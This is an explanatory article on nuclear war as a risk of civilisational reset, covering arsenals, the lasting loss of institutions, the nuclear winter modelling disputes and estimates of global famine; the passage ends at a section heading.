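# Nuclear war as a risk of civilisational reset: mass death, the loss of institutions, and the long-run future

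## What is the difference between killing most people and resetting a civilisation?

Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, when the United States destroyed the Japanese cities of Hiroshima and Nagasaki with one bomb each in August 1945. A large nuclear war today could kill more people than any past disaster, at first through blast, fire and radiation and later through hunger. It could also wreck institutions, the lasting rules and organisations by which people govern, trade, do research and settle disputes. Survivors would need these to feed themselves and rebuild.

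People usually measure a nuclear war by its death toll, which is a poor guide to the damage done to institutions. "Civilisational reset" is a working term for a loss of institutions and social order so wide that survivors must build new ones, whether or not most people have died. How much a reset would matter for the long-run future, compared with human extinction, depends on what is lost and what remains.

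### The weapons and their targets

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, puts the total at about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Some 9,745 of them were in military stockpiles, available for use, and the rest were awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 of the stockpiled warheads were deployed with missiles and aircraft, including 2,100 to 2,200 on ballistic missiles at high alert.

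Russia (5,420) and the United States (5,042) own nearly all of the world's nuclear warheads. China has about 620 and no other state has more than 370, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a table that the Federation of American Scientists keeps up to date. The world total has fallen from a peak of roughly 70,300 in 1986, and it is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that the usable stockpile grew by about 130 in the year to January 2026, partly because they revised their reading of Russian deployments. All these figures are estimates, and they have become harder to make since 2023, when the United States and Russia stopped exchanging the public data on deployed strategic warheads required by New START, the treaty that capped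 those warheads. The treaty expired in February 2026, and nothing has replaced it.

What a nuclear war destroys depends heavily on where the warheads land. Strategists have traditionally separated "counterforce" strikes, on missile silos, bases, command posts and transport hubs, from "countervalue" strikes, on cities, civilians and the infrastructure they live by. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a study by a committee of the US National Academies, notes that both terms are now out of date as descriptions of US strategy. The distinction is still useful. In the committee's largest scenario, a war between the United States and Russia, 400 of 2,000 warheads explode in or beside urban areas of more than 100,000 people. Its scenario for a war between the United States and China uses only 400 warheads, but 180 of them, nearly half, explode in or beside urban areas. Both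 scenarios are inputs for modelling, and the committee attaches no probability to either.

The two kinds of strike are also hard to separate in practice. Some military targets are in or near cities. A command post is a military target even when the people inside it run the state, so an attack that spares most civilians might still remove a government.

### Five things a war can destroy

A civilisation could lose five different things in a nuclear war: people, physical capital, technical knowledge, institutions and shared values. Physical capital includes houses, power lines, ports, factories and tractors. Technical knowledge is partly in books and partly in the skills of people who have done the work before. Shared values are roughly what people think they owe one another, including whether they should trust a stranger's promise or accept a lost election.

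None of these losses strictly entails the others. A pandemic could kill enormous numbers and leave every building standing, whereas a nuclear war would probably destroy the cities of the countries under attack. That contrast comes from Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, a paper by fourteen researchers that tries to set up the distant future of civilisation as a subject for study. Knowledge comes apart from people in both directions. Most city dwellers alive today could not grow their own food or make dirty water safe to drink, and yet many surviving libraries would hold instructions for both. (A manual for a power station is less help, if nobody is left who has ever run one.)

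Institutions consist largely of expectations. A tax office that loses its building can carry on in a school gymnasium, but even a fully staffed office in an undamaged building is not much use if people stop believing that their neighbours will pay. Survivors could also lose values while keeping knowledge. Baum and colleagues raise the possibility that survivors would blame industry for the catastrophe and refuse to rebuild it, even if the engineering textbooks survived. It also matters who survives, as well as how many. Baum and colleagues suspect that the scientific outlook would be less likely to last if the survivors were mainly hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers.

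These losses are separable in principle, but in practice one tends to cause another. Most people now get their food and water from systems that other people run. A large population can survive a catastrophe if those systems keep working, but if they fail, Baum and colleagues expect the survivors to be mostly people who already provided for themselves or had prepared. A breakdown of institutions can therefore kill far more people than the bombs that caused it, and deaths on that scale would also destroy much practical knowledge. An estimate of deaths from a nuclear war depends on some assumption about which institutions keep working, even if that assumption is unstated.

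### Two invented countries

Take two countries, Tarsia and Merrow, with 40 million people each.

No bomb falls on Tarsia, a hypothetical country, but smoke from burning cities abroad dims the sun and three harvests fail. Hunger and the diseases that come with it kill 20 million people, from every region and social rank. Parliament loses half its members and fills the seats by election, a year late. People hate the ration office, but almost all of them obey it, and it keeps issuing cards. The courts work through a backlog of inheritance cases under the old civil code, and the universities reopen with half their staff. Twenty years later Tarsia still has the same constitution, though it is poor, sparsely populated and in mourning.

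Merrow, a hypothetical country of 40 million, loses 4 million people in one afternoon, nearly all of them in the capital and two other cities. The dead include the cabinet, the senior judges, the general staff and the directors of the central bank. The land registry burns. The other 36 million people survive, as do most of the farmland and power stations, but nobody can say who has the right to give orders. Four generals each claim that right, and provinces stop sending taxes and print their own money. When the fighting ends nine years later, the winner rules by decree from a northern port. Engineers still run the grid and children still learn calculus, but no court, party or law from before the war has any authority.

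Counted in deaths, Tarsia's disaster was five times as bad. Only Merrow has had a reset.

Deaths spread evenly shrink every organisation without removing any of them, while deaths at the centre remove the few thousand people, and the records, on which everyone else relied. The example exaggerates this contrast, because real famines do not kill evenly and a government that watched half its citizens starve would be lucky to keep the obedience of the rest. How real states have fared under such losses is a question for history, but the example does show that the size of a loss and its location are different variables, and that a death toll measures only the size.

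Merrow's fate is also not a *civilisational* reset, because its neighbours still have working banks, courts and universities. They could lend it money, send trained people and provide a model to copy. Civilisation would be reset only if the damage were so widespread that no society with working institutions was strong enough to help.

### Collapse, recovery and catastrophe

The nearest established term is civilisational collapse, meaning a large and persistent loss of the political, economic and technical capacities that sustain present civilisation. This is close to the definition Sienicki and Sienicki proposed in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026). Their paper is about risks from artificial intelligence, but the definition does not depend on the cause. They set no numerical threshold and leave those studying a particular case to specify which functions matter and how much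 restoration would be enough.

Collapse and reset overlap but are not the same. Laboratories and power stations could keep running under an entirely new political order, which would be a reset without a collapse. A region could also fall back to farming by hand but keep its village councils and religious courts, which would be a collapse that leaves much of the old order in place.

Recovery means the return of industrial and scientific capacity after a collapse, but not necessarily of the same institutions or values. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise argue that recovery need not recreate present institutions, so long as people regain the capacities that a viable future requires.

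Baum and colleagues use a broader term, "sub-extinction catastrophe", for a disaster that some people survive into a world qualitatively unlike the present one. They classify the aftermath by technology. Survivors may have neither agriculture nor industry, or only agriculture, and from there they may recover, stay at that level or die out. The paper plots these paths over time on a deliberately unlabelled vertical axis, which represents the total size of civilisation on whatever measure one prefers. This is a sensible way to show survival and regrowth, but a recovery that ends in a world of elected governments would trace the same line as one that ends in a single police state with equal population and output.

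Baum and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and ask that any such chart come with a description in words. "Reset" refers to the part of the change that the chart leaves out. Baum and colleagues think a re-emerged civilisation would probably differ from this one, but the differences they feel able to project are mostly material. They tentatively expect it to be smaller, chiefly because fossil fuels would be depleted, and say that social and intellectual conditions are harder to foresee.

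An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-run potential. Extinction is the plain case, but a definition that stopped there would miss too much. The philosopher Hilary Greaves lists other outcomes that seem similarly bad. In one, an all-out nuclear war leaves a much smaller humanity at subsistence level and advanced technological civilisation never returns. In another, an oppressive regime takes permanent control of the world. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, brings such cases in by using extinction as a yardstick. Let V be the value of the future, C the event in question and X the immediate, painless extinction of humanity. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

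E[V] − E[V | C] > α (E[V] − E[V | X])

where E[V] is the expected value of the future as things stand, E[V | C] is its expected value given C, and α is some large fraction. Greaves mentions 90% and says that 50% would also be reasonable. (Her preferred version counts only what C would bring about, and ignores bad news that C would merely reveal.) On this approach, she suggests, talk of lost value and talk of lost potential come to the same thing once "potential" is properly understood.

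Suppose the future is worth 100 now and nothing after extinction, and α is 50%. A war that left a 90% chance of full recovery and a 10% chance of a permanent collapse worth close to nothing would lower the expected value to about 90. It would not count as an existential catastrophe, even though the permanent collapse it risked would. If the chance of recovery were only 40%, the expected value would fall by about 60, and the war would count as an existential catastrophe on the day it happened, before anyone could know whether civilisation would recover.

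The formula's result depends on the judgement that goes into V. Greaves accepts that the yardstick fails for anyone who does not think early extinction is enormously bad, and some respectable views in population ethics imply that it is not. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the whole field, raises a related worry about how researchers can keep their own assumptions out of analyses that affect people who do not share their values. The worry is most serious for a reset, because calling one a disaster for the long-run future means ranking one set of institutions above another.

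A trajectory change is a lasting change, for better or worse, in how well the long-run future goes, short of extinction. It need not destroy most of the future's value. In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue that such changes can be substantial because values, institutions and distributions of power may become locked in (very hard to reverse). A reset would produce a trajectory change if the new order differed from the old in important ways and those differences lasted, but not if they wore off after a few centuries.

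With those terms in hand, the possible outcomes of a nuclear war fall into five rows.

| Outcome | Lost | Remaining | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage with continuity | Lives, cities, output | States, laws, industry, science | No |
| Collapse, then recovery of similar institutions | Government, industry and trade, for decades or centuries | Survivors, and enough knowledge and memory to rebuild along old lines | No |
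| Collapse, then recovery with different institutions | The old political order, perhaps the old values | Survivors; industry and science return | Only if the new order is bad enough and lasts |
| Permanent collapse | Any realistic route back to an advanced civilisation | Living people, probably few and poor | Yes, if most of humanity's potential goes with it |
| Extinction | Everyone | Ruins | Yes |

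Nobody could tell which row of this table a war belongs in by inspecting the damage soon afterwards. Even two hundred years on, a world with a tenth of today's population farming by hand under local strongmen would fit any of the three middle rows, because they differ in what happens later. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore treat the duration of a collapse and its recoverability as different properties. A collapse can last for centuries and still be recoverable, and failure to recover by some date does not prove that recovery will never happen. Two catastrophes with equal losses could also have different long-run outcomes if only one left knowledge, cooperation and the means of rebuilding in place. A collapse that lasted long enough could still end in extinction. Baum and colleagues point out that a small, isolated population might survive for many generations but would be unlikely to escape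 every later disaster for thousands or millions of years.

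## How would a nuclear war cool the climate, and how certain is it?

In the example of Tarsia, no bomb hit the country, but it lost half its people because smoke from foreign cities dimmed the sun. In a nuclear winter, burning cities send soot into the stratosphere, the dry layer of air above the weather, where it blocks sunlight for years and cools the climate. The cooling would harm countries that took no part in the war, including those whose farms, banks and governments might otherwise have helped the survivors.

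Climate modellers mostly agree on how five million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere would affect the climate, but they disagree about how much soot a nuclear war would put there. Published estimates of that amount for the same war differ by a factor of about twenty.

### From targets to temperature

How much burns depends first on the choice of targets. A warhead that explodes over a missile silo in open country will burn little except grass and crops, whereas one that explodes over a city centre can ignite homes, offices, fuel tanks and asphalt roofs. The area that catches fire also depends on the weapon's yield, which is its explosive energy measured in tonnes of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15,000 tonnes (15 kilotons) and burned about 13 km². Modellers usually assume that the burned area grows in proportion to yield.

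How much soot a fire makes depends on the amount of fuel per square metre, the share of it that burns, and the soot each burned kilogram gives off. The soot's effect on climate then depends mostly on how high it rises. Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. Smoke that reaches the upper troposphere, the top of the weather layer, can keep rising into the stratosphere without the fire's heat. In this process, called self-lofting, soot absorbs sunlight and heats the surrounding air, which rises and carries the soot with it. No rain falls in the stratosphere, so soot leaves it only when particles clump together and sink, or when slow air currents carry them down.

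The mass of soot that reaches the upper atmosphere, the soot injection, is a product of six factors:

S = N × A × L × b × e × f

N is the number of explosions over urban areas, and A is the area that each one burns. L is the fuel load in kilograms per square metre, b is the share of the fuel that burns, and e is the mass of soot produced per kilogram burned. The last factor, f, is the share of the soot that reaches the upper troposphere or higher. Researchers feed the product, S, into a climate model, which calculates how long the soot stays aloft and how much the climate cools.

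*Rapidly expanding nuclear arsenals in Pakistan and India portend regional and global catastrophe* (Toon, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) gives a value for every factor. For burned area, it uses the Hiroshima figure of 13 km² for a 15-kiloton weapon. It estimates fuel from population, at 11,000 kg of flammable material per inhabitant, which covers buildings and their contents at home and at work. It assumes that all of this fuel burns, that 2% of its mass becomes soot, and that rain removes 20% of the soot as it rises (f = 0.8).

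Suppose 100 such bombs explode over districts with 20,000 people per km², about the density of the part of Hamburg that burned in the Second World War. At that density, the fuel load is 220 kg per square metre. Each fire burns 2.86 million tonnes of fuel and gives off about 57,000 tonnes of soot, of which 46,000 reach the upper troposphere. The hundred fires inject 4.6 Tg of soot there (a teragram, Tg, is a million tonnes), close to the 5 Tg that most studies of a small regional war have used.

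Two of the inputs are seriously disputed. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States used a fuel load of only 10.7 kg per square metre for a suburb of Atlanta, and its results imply that about 5% of the soot rises above the weather. The calculation below uses those two values and leaves everything else unchanged.

| Fuel load | 80% of soot lofted | 5% of soot lofted |
|---|---|---|
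| 220 kg per m² (dense city) | 4.6 Tg | 0.29 Tg |
| 10.7 kg per m² (suburb) | 0.22 Tg | 0.014 Tg |

The largest result is about 330 times the smallest, for the same number and size of bombs. A city that makes more soot probably also lofts a larger share of it, because a heavier fuel load makes a hotter fire, which drives smoke higher.

The other inputs are uncertain too. The figure of 11,000 kg per person comes from surveys of the developed world in the 1980s. Applied to South Asian cities, it gives fuel loads within the range of 230 to 630 kg per square metre that one study found for the cores of American cities around 1980, but residential San Jose had only about 13. Toon and some of the same colleagues once suggested that poorer countries might have half as much fuel per person. They now think that rural areas distorted that estimate, and point out that Indian offices hold about as much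 flammable material as British ones. They admit that assuming all the fuel burns gives an upper limit. Rubble in the most heavily blasted part of a city might bury 20% or more of the fuel, but they leave this out because they lack data.

### Four decades of simulations

In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks drew attention to the smoke from a nuclear war, mainly from burning forests. A year later Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Carl Sagan and two colleagues extended the analysis to burning cities, in the paper that made "nuclear winter" famous. The National Academies summarise its central case as a war with 5,000 megatons of explosive yield, which produced about 225 Tg of smoke. Roughly 30% of this was black carbon, which strongly absorbs light. In the model, temperatures in the interior of the northern continents fell to about −23°C, and the thick smoke lasted three or four weeks. The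 model was simple and did not simulate winds or ocean currents. A US National Research Council study in 1985 assumed 180 Tg of smoke and reported that comparable models cooled the land by 10 to 20°C within 10 to 25 days.

Arsenals have shrunk by more than four-fifths since then, but in newer models, which extend much higher into the atmosphere, the soot rises far beyond the reach of rain and stays up for years. *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (Robock, Oman and colleagues, 2007) simulated a war with 100 Hiroshima-size bombs on subtropical cities, using less than 0.03% of the explosive yield in the world's arsenals. With 5 Tg of soot injected into the simulated atmosphere, the global average temperature fell by 1.25°C, mostly in the first three years, and the effect lasted about a decade.

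Toon and colleagues updated that war scenario for arsenals of 250 warheads each, which they thought India and Pakistan might have by 2025. In their version, terrorists kill much of the Indian government, Indian tanks cross the border, Pakistan uses small nuclear weapons against them, and within a week the two countries are destroying each other's cities. After allowing for weapons held back, failures and isolated targets, they counted 150 explosions over Indian urban areas and 100 over Pakistani ones. They modelled three yields because those of both arsenals are poorly known. Weapons of 15 kilotons produced 16.1 Tg of soot, 50 kilotons produced 27.3 Tg, and 100 kilotons produced 36.6 Tg.

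The model, which couples atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice, starts with the soot above each target on the day of the attack. In the simulations, sunlight at the ground fell by 20 to 35% and the global average temperature fell by 2 to 5°C. The cooling peaked about three years after the war, stayed near its peak for about four years and took more than a decade to wear off. Land cooled more than the global average, and in the middle case much of North America and Europe cooled by over 10°C. For comparison, at the coldest point of the last ice age the world was 3 to 8°C colder than before industrialisation, although that cold lasted for thousands of years.

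Scientists have observed self-lofting, one part of this mechanism, in wildfire smoke. In August 2017, forest fires in British Columbia put about 0.006 Tg of black carbon into the stratosphere, and the smoke rose from 12 km to above 23 km in roughly two months. But even the 15-kiloton war would involve almost 3,000 times as much black carbon, and no one has observed how a cloud of that size behaves.

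*Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) reports the standard simulation of a war between the two countries. The simulation injected 150 Tg of soot over them during one week in May and followed the climate for 20 years. The paper compares the results with a 2007 simulation that used the same mass of soot in a different model, with coarser resolution and soot particles of fixed size. In the newer model, the particles could stick together and grow.

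In both models, the world cooled by about 9°C at the peak. In the newer one, sunlight at the surface stayed below 40% of normal for three years. Temperatures were lowest about two years after the war because the oceans lose heat slowly. Parts of North America and Eurasia were at least 20°C colder than usual for up to three summers. In Iowa, the daily minimum rose above freezing on only one of 730 days. Global rainfall fell by as much as 58%. The soot particles in the newer model were larger and sank faster, so less than 2 Tg was left after ten years, against 19 Tg in the older one. Sunlight was back to normal by then, but the world was still 0.5 to 1°C colder than normal up to 15 years after the war.

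The agreement between the two models increases confidence in the climate physics, but it doesn't test whether 150 Tg is the right input. That figure is rounded down from an earlier estimate of 180 Tg for 4,400 explosions of 100 kilotons each over urban areas. Coupe and colleagues call the scenario near the worst case. The National Academies committee's largest war scenario has 400 explosions in or beside urban areas. At the earlier estimate's rate of about 0.04 Tg per explosion, 400 explosions would inject about 16 Tg, as much as the smallest of Toon's three India–Pakistan cases. The true number could be higher, because the first few hundred targets on any list tend to be the most crowded, or lower, because some of the 400 explosions would hit the edge of a town. This rough calculation suggests that a war between the two largest nuclear powers could cool the world by closer to 2°C than 9°C,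 depending on how many warheads hit cities.

Cooling also increases less than proportionally with soot. Direct sunlight weakens exponentially as smoke thickens, so the first few teragrams block a good deal of light and later ones block less. In these simulations, thirty times as much soot (150 Tg rather than 5 Tg) produces about seven times the cooling.

### The dispute with Los Alamos

All the modern simulations above come from one group of researchers, centred on Rutgers University and the University of Colorado. The main challenge to their work came from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first US nuclear weapons. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2018) modelled the same war with 100 bombs of 15 kilotons. They tried to calculate how high the smoke would rise, which earlier studies had assumed, by linking models of the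 fireball, the spread of the fire, the rise of its smoke and the climate's response.

Most of their soot stayed below 12 km, about the top of weather systems, so rain could remove it. Only 0.20 to 0.24 Tg rose higher, according to the National Academies, and the changes in temperature, sunlight and rainfall were too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. The team then ran its climate model with 5 Tg placed in the stratosphere, and the surface cooled by up to 2°C, somewhat more than Robock and colleagues had found. Both groups therefore get serious cooling from the same soot at the same height, but they disagree about the fires and smoke plumes.

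The disagreement is also less about the total amount of soot than one might expect. Mother Jones' *Even a Small Nuclear War Could Trigger a Global Apocalypse* (2019) put the Los Alamos total at about 4 million tons. That is a surprising amount from a thinly built suburb, because at Toon's soot yield of 2%, a hundred Hiroshima-sized fires with so little fuel would produce less than 0.3 million tons. The Los Alamos calculation must therefore have used a much higher soot yield or a larger burned area. Its final figure is low because only about one-twentieth of the soot rose above the weather.

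Alan Robock of Rutgers and colleagues published a comment with four objections. The fuel load was too low and the surface wind too strong for a firestorm, in which many fires merge into one column that sucks air in from all sides. The model left out latent heat, the energy that water vapour releases when it condenses into cloud, which gives a smoke plume extra lift. And the simulated fire ran for only 40 minutes. (The firestorm at Hiroshima took two to three hours to develop fully and died down after about six.)

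The Los Alamos team answered in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*. They ran further simulations over a range of fuel loads, including two heavy enough for a firestorm, and noted that their wind speed of 2.4 metres per second was below the usual firestorm limit of 3.6. They accepted that more work was needed on latent heat. This is a considerable concession, because the missing heat affects how high the soot rises, which is the point in dispute. The extra simulations do weaken the complaint that the team had looked only at a suburb, and they are a reason not to assume that any firestorm will send most of its soot into the stratosphere.

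Toon and colleagues separately argued that the Atlanta site, about 8 km from the city centre, had about a tenth of the fuel load of the least crowded urban target in their own study. That comparison works for 15-kiloton weapons, but larger weapons also burn the suburbs. For 100-kiloton weapons, the last Pakistani target on their list has only about 1,600 people per km². By their own rule, that means less than 18 kg of fuel per square metre, not so far above the Atlanta figure. They concede that some smaller Pakistani cities would have enough fuel for a firestorm only in the centre, but they still count the soot from such targets as though it all rose in the same way.

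A third group, which included scientists at Lawrence Livermore, the other US laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, got results in between. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues (2020) simulated individual fire plumes with a weather model, fed the resulting soot into a global climate model, and varied the fuel load. Fires in dense urban areas cooled the world by 1 to 1.5°C, ZME Science reported, while fires only in suburbs had little or no effect. Even in the dense case, the soot disturbed the climate for about four years, compared with eight to fifteen in earlier studies.

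Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, compared the Los Alamos work with a 2014 study by Michael Mills and colleagues, which found that a regional war would cause a global nuclear winter. Hess attributed their disagreement to how each group treated the source of the soot and the kind of fire each expected in a crowded city. This explanation fits what Wagman and colleagues found when they varied the fuel in a single set of models.

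| Simulation | Soot | Peak global cooling | Timing and duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robock and colleagues | 5 Tg | 1.25°C | Deepest within 3 years; lasts about 10 |
| Reisner and colleagues, test with soot placed in the stratosphere | 5 Tg | 2°C | Peak within 5 years |
| Reisner and colleagues, soot from their own fire model | 0.20–0.24 Tg above 12 km | Not distinguishable from normal variation | None |
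| Wagman and colleagues, dense cities | 100 urban fires | 1–1.5°C | About 4 years of disturbance |
| Toon and colleagues | 16–37 Tg | 2–5°C | Peak at about 3 years; lasts over 10 |
| Coupe and colleagues | 150 Tg | About 9°C | Lowest at about 2 years; traces after 15 |

Outsiders have found the results hard to check, which is a better reason for caution than the fact that Los Alamos builds nuclear weapons or that Coupe and colleagues end their paper with a call for disarmament. Jehn (2026), in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, notes that independent researchers cannot reproduce the Los Alamos calculation because its data and code are not easily available. Jehn also observes that the studies on the other side come from few people and often reuse the same model output, so a long list of papers about the effects of nuclear winter may contain only a handful of independent tests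 of whether it would happen.

On the present evidence, many large fires in dense city centres would probably cool the climate noticeably for a few years to a decade, while a hundred fires in thinly built suburbs would probably have little effect. It is still unclear how readily a modern city of concrete towers would burn, and Jehn summarises estimates of the consequences as ranging from nuclear winter being impossible to it being guaranteed.

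### The National Academies' review

In June 2025 the National Academies published an independent review requested by the US Congress. Besides the wars with 2,000 and 400 warheads, the committee proposed two smaller scenarios: an exchange of 150 warheads between regional powers and a single detonation. It ran no models of its own and did not estimate how much any of these scenarios would cool the world. Its remit excluded radioactive fallout. The review is therefore neither an estimate of the total harm of a nuclear war nor a finding on whether nuclear winter would follow one.

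The committee considers the climate system itself fairly well understood, but finds that much less is known about how a war would be fought, how cities would burn and how societies would respond. It goes through the physical steps in turn.

- **Targets.** Some earlier studies had whole arsenals exploding. The committee thinks about half a stockpile is more plausible, because a state would keep some weapons back to deter others, and it expects targets to lie mostly outside cities.
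- **Fuel and fire.** Few data exist on what modern urban areas contain, and past city fires may be a poor guide now that building materials and fire standards have changed. A blast wave can put out flames or start new ones. Burning rubble is poorly understood, as is the value of firefighters after an attack that has wrecked the water mains.
- **Soot.** The amount of black carbon is highly uncertain, and so is its ratio to organic carbon, the paler and less absorbing part of smoke. That ratio affects how strongly smoke heats up, how high it rises and how long it stays. Most simulations, Coupe's among them, inject pure black carbon.
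- **Height.** Atmospheric models can predict the rise of a plume quite well if they have the right heat from the fire below, but existing fire models often fail to supply it. Nobody knows how much soot rain would remove on the way up.
- **Cooling.** Climate models simplify how soot particles grow and absorb light, and few studies have looked at sudden cooling, as opposed to slow warming.

These uncertainties accumulate from one step to the next. The committee warns that different reasonable assumptions about the smoke can produce vastly different outcomes for the same war. The evidence therefore doesn't justify confidence either that a nuclear war would severely cool the climate or that it wouldn't. This uncertainty doesn't make severe cooling unlikely, and the committee says that many detonations in areas with heavy fuel loads may spread soot through the stratosphere for years.

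The National Academies mainly recommend model comparison projects, in which different groups run the same cases and publish how their results differ, as climate scientists have long done for global warming. One group of specialists would set upper and lower bounds for a quantity such as fuel load and pass them to the fire modellers, who would pass their own bounds to the next group. The Academies hope this would show which step causes a disagreement. In the Los Alamos dispute, the obvious test would be for both sides and a third group to simulate a dense South Asian city with moist air and a fire that burns for several hours.

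Measurements would help as much as models. The notice for Brian Toon's Stanford lecture, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), lists some feasible ones: satellite surveys of building types and volumes to improve fuel estimates, aircraft data on wildfire smoke, and samples of smoke from burning buildings, which nobody has yet taken. As of October 2026, no US federal agency had set up a research programme.

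### The United Nations panel

On 24 December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution creating an independent scientific panel of 21 experts to carry out a wider review than the American committee's. The Secretary-General appointed the experts to serve in a personal capacity. According to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the panel will examine the physical and social effects of a nuclear war over days, weeks and decades. Unlike the American committee, it will cover radiation. It will also consider agriculture, public health and the world economy, and identify where more research is needed. The UN's previous study of the subject dates from 1988.

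The panel cannot easily make up for the shortage of independent simulations. Jehn's paper, which began as an invited submission to the panel, calls for the same kind of model comparison as the National Academies do. Politics may also limit the panel's influence. Participants at a workshop in June 2026 said that Nordic governments had abstained on UN resolutions about the effects of nuclear war, reportedly because they feared that others would use such efforts against NATO's policy of deterrence (Pugwash, *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War*, 2026). The panel's report is due in 2027.

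## How many people would starve, and what would decide it?

Two research teams have studied the same nuclear war, with the same amount of soot. One found that more than five billion people could starve, and the other found that, at least in theory, nobody would have to. The second team took its crop losses from the first, but they differ over whether countries would go on trading the remaining food, how much of it animals would eat, how strictly governments would ration it, and how quickly anyone could produce more without a normal summer.

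### How cold becomes hunger

A crop needs a certain amount of accumulated warmth to ripen. In a cold year it ripens late, and if the season ends first, the farmer harvests little or nothing. Weaker sunlight also slows growth, and a cooler climate brings less rain to regions that depend on summer monsoons. The losses are greatest in the north, where the growing season is already short, but some hot countries might have better harvests than now.

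Hunger would lag behind the failed harvests because people would first eat stored food. García Martínez, Behr and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient foods for preventing global famine*, put the world's stocks at about six months of food. Governments would probably start restricting food exports long before those stocks ran out. Several did so in much milder shortages during the rice crisis of 2007 and 2008, at the start of the Covid pandemic in 2020, and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. A country that imports half its grain could then go hungry even after a fairly good harvest of its own.

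### The estimate of five billion deaths

Most later work relies on an estimate by Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues (2022), a team that overlaps with the nuclear-winter group at Rutgers and Colorado. They took the simulated weather after six wars, with 5 to 150 Tg of soot, and fed it into a crop model and a fishery model. The crop model calculated yields of maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat on existing farmland, and the fishery model calculated the wild catch from sea temperature and plankton growth. The team assumed that yields of all other crops would fall in the same proportion as these four, and estimated meat and milk from the grass and feed left for animals.

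With 5 Tg of soot, cropland cooled by up to 1.5°C and the four crops yielded 7% fewer calories over the first five years, which would be a larger shortfall than any since the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization began its records in 1961. With 47 Tg, the loss reached 50%. With 150 Tg, cropland cooled by almost 15°C and the loss was about 90% in the third and fourth years. Fish were less affected, but wild sea fish provide only about 0.5% of the world's calories.

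To estimate deaths from their calorie figures, the team assumed that people would finish all stored food in the first year and that all international food trade would stop. For their main figures, they also assumed that people would eat half the grain otherwise fed to livestock. In the calculation, each country then keeps as many of its people alive as it can by giving them 1,911 kcal a day and everyone else nothing.

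| Soot | Explosions over urban targets | Direct deaths | Without food by the end of the second year | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 Tg | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 Tg | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.43 billion | 21% |
| 37 Tg | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.08 billion | 31% |
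| 47 Tg | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.51 billion | 37% |
| 150 Tg | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.34 billion | 80% |

The shares are percentages of the 6.7 billion people who lived in the modelled countries in 2010. The first five wars are between India and Pakistan, and the last has targets in the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. In every case, hunger kills at least nine times as many people as the explosions do. The figure of five billion deaths is for a war near the worst case. The largest scenario in the National Academies' review, roughly estimated at 16 Tg of soot, would correspond to about 900 million deaths from hunger.

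Xia and colleagues also estimated that if trade stopped in an ordinary year, with no war and normal harvests, countries could support only 94.8% of their people. About 350 million people would be left without food. Oddly, that is more than the 255 million in the 5 Tg row, where people also eat some of the animals' grain. If the whole world shared its food evenly, everyone would have enough at 5 Tg, even with as much livestock as now. The same would be true at 47 Tg if people also ate all the feed grain and wasted nothing at home. By the team's figures, the 2.5 billion deaths in the 47 Tg row therefore come from a failure to share food, and the world has too little food only in the 150 Tg case.

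Eating grain that would otherwise feed livestock helps most in rich countries. With 16 Tg of soot, the calories available to Americans fall by 46% if they keep raising animals as before, but by less than 1% if people eat half the feed grain. In China, the same change only reduces the fall from 47% to 41%. At 150 Tg, it hardly helps anywhere because there is so little grain to redirect.

The model assumes that when a country runs short of food, some people get enough to survive and the rest get nothing. In a country of 10 million with enough food for 5 million, half the population would live. Equal shares would give each person about 955 kcal a day, and few people could live on that for long. It is hard to imagine a ration office openly denying food to half the population and keeping the public's obedience. Messier ways of sharing would probably kill more people, so the estimate is optimistic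 on this point.

Australia does best at 150 Tg. Without trade, wheat would supply almost half of its calories, and in the simulation Australian spring wheat loses little or even gains. New Zealand also suffers less than most. Both would probably receive large numbers of refugees. At 27 Tg, India and Pakistan lose less than 10% of their calories from crops and fish to the change in climate, while nuclear-armed countries further north lose between 30% and 86%. (This leaves out the bombs, which in that scenario would have fallen on India and Pakistan.)

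Xia and colleagues used only one crop model and one fishery model, and above 5 Tg they simulated each war only once. They left out killing frosts, stronger ultraviolet light and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, all of which would make the famine worse. They also left out cold-hardy crop varieties and new foods, which would make it milder. At 5 Tg, their crop model gives smaller losses than the average of six others. Jehn points out in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* that the darker scenarios are less certain because modellers have not calibrated crop models for such dim light. Pennsylvania State University and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that promotes emergency foods, were still growing test crops under such conditions in early 2026.

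### How the same harvest could feed everyone

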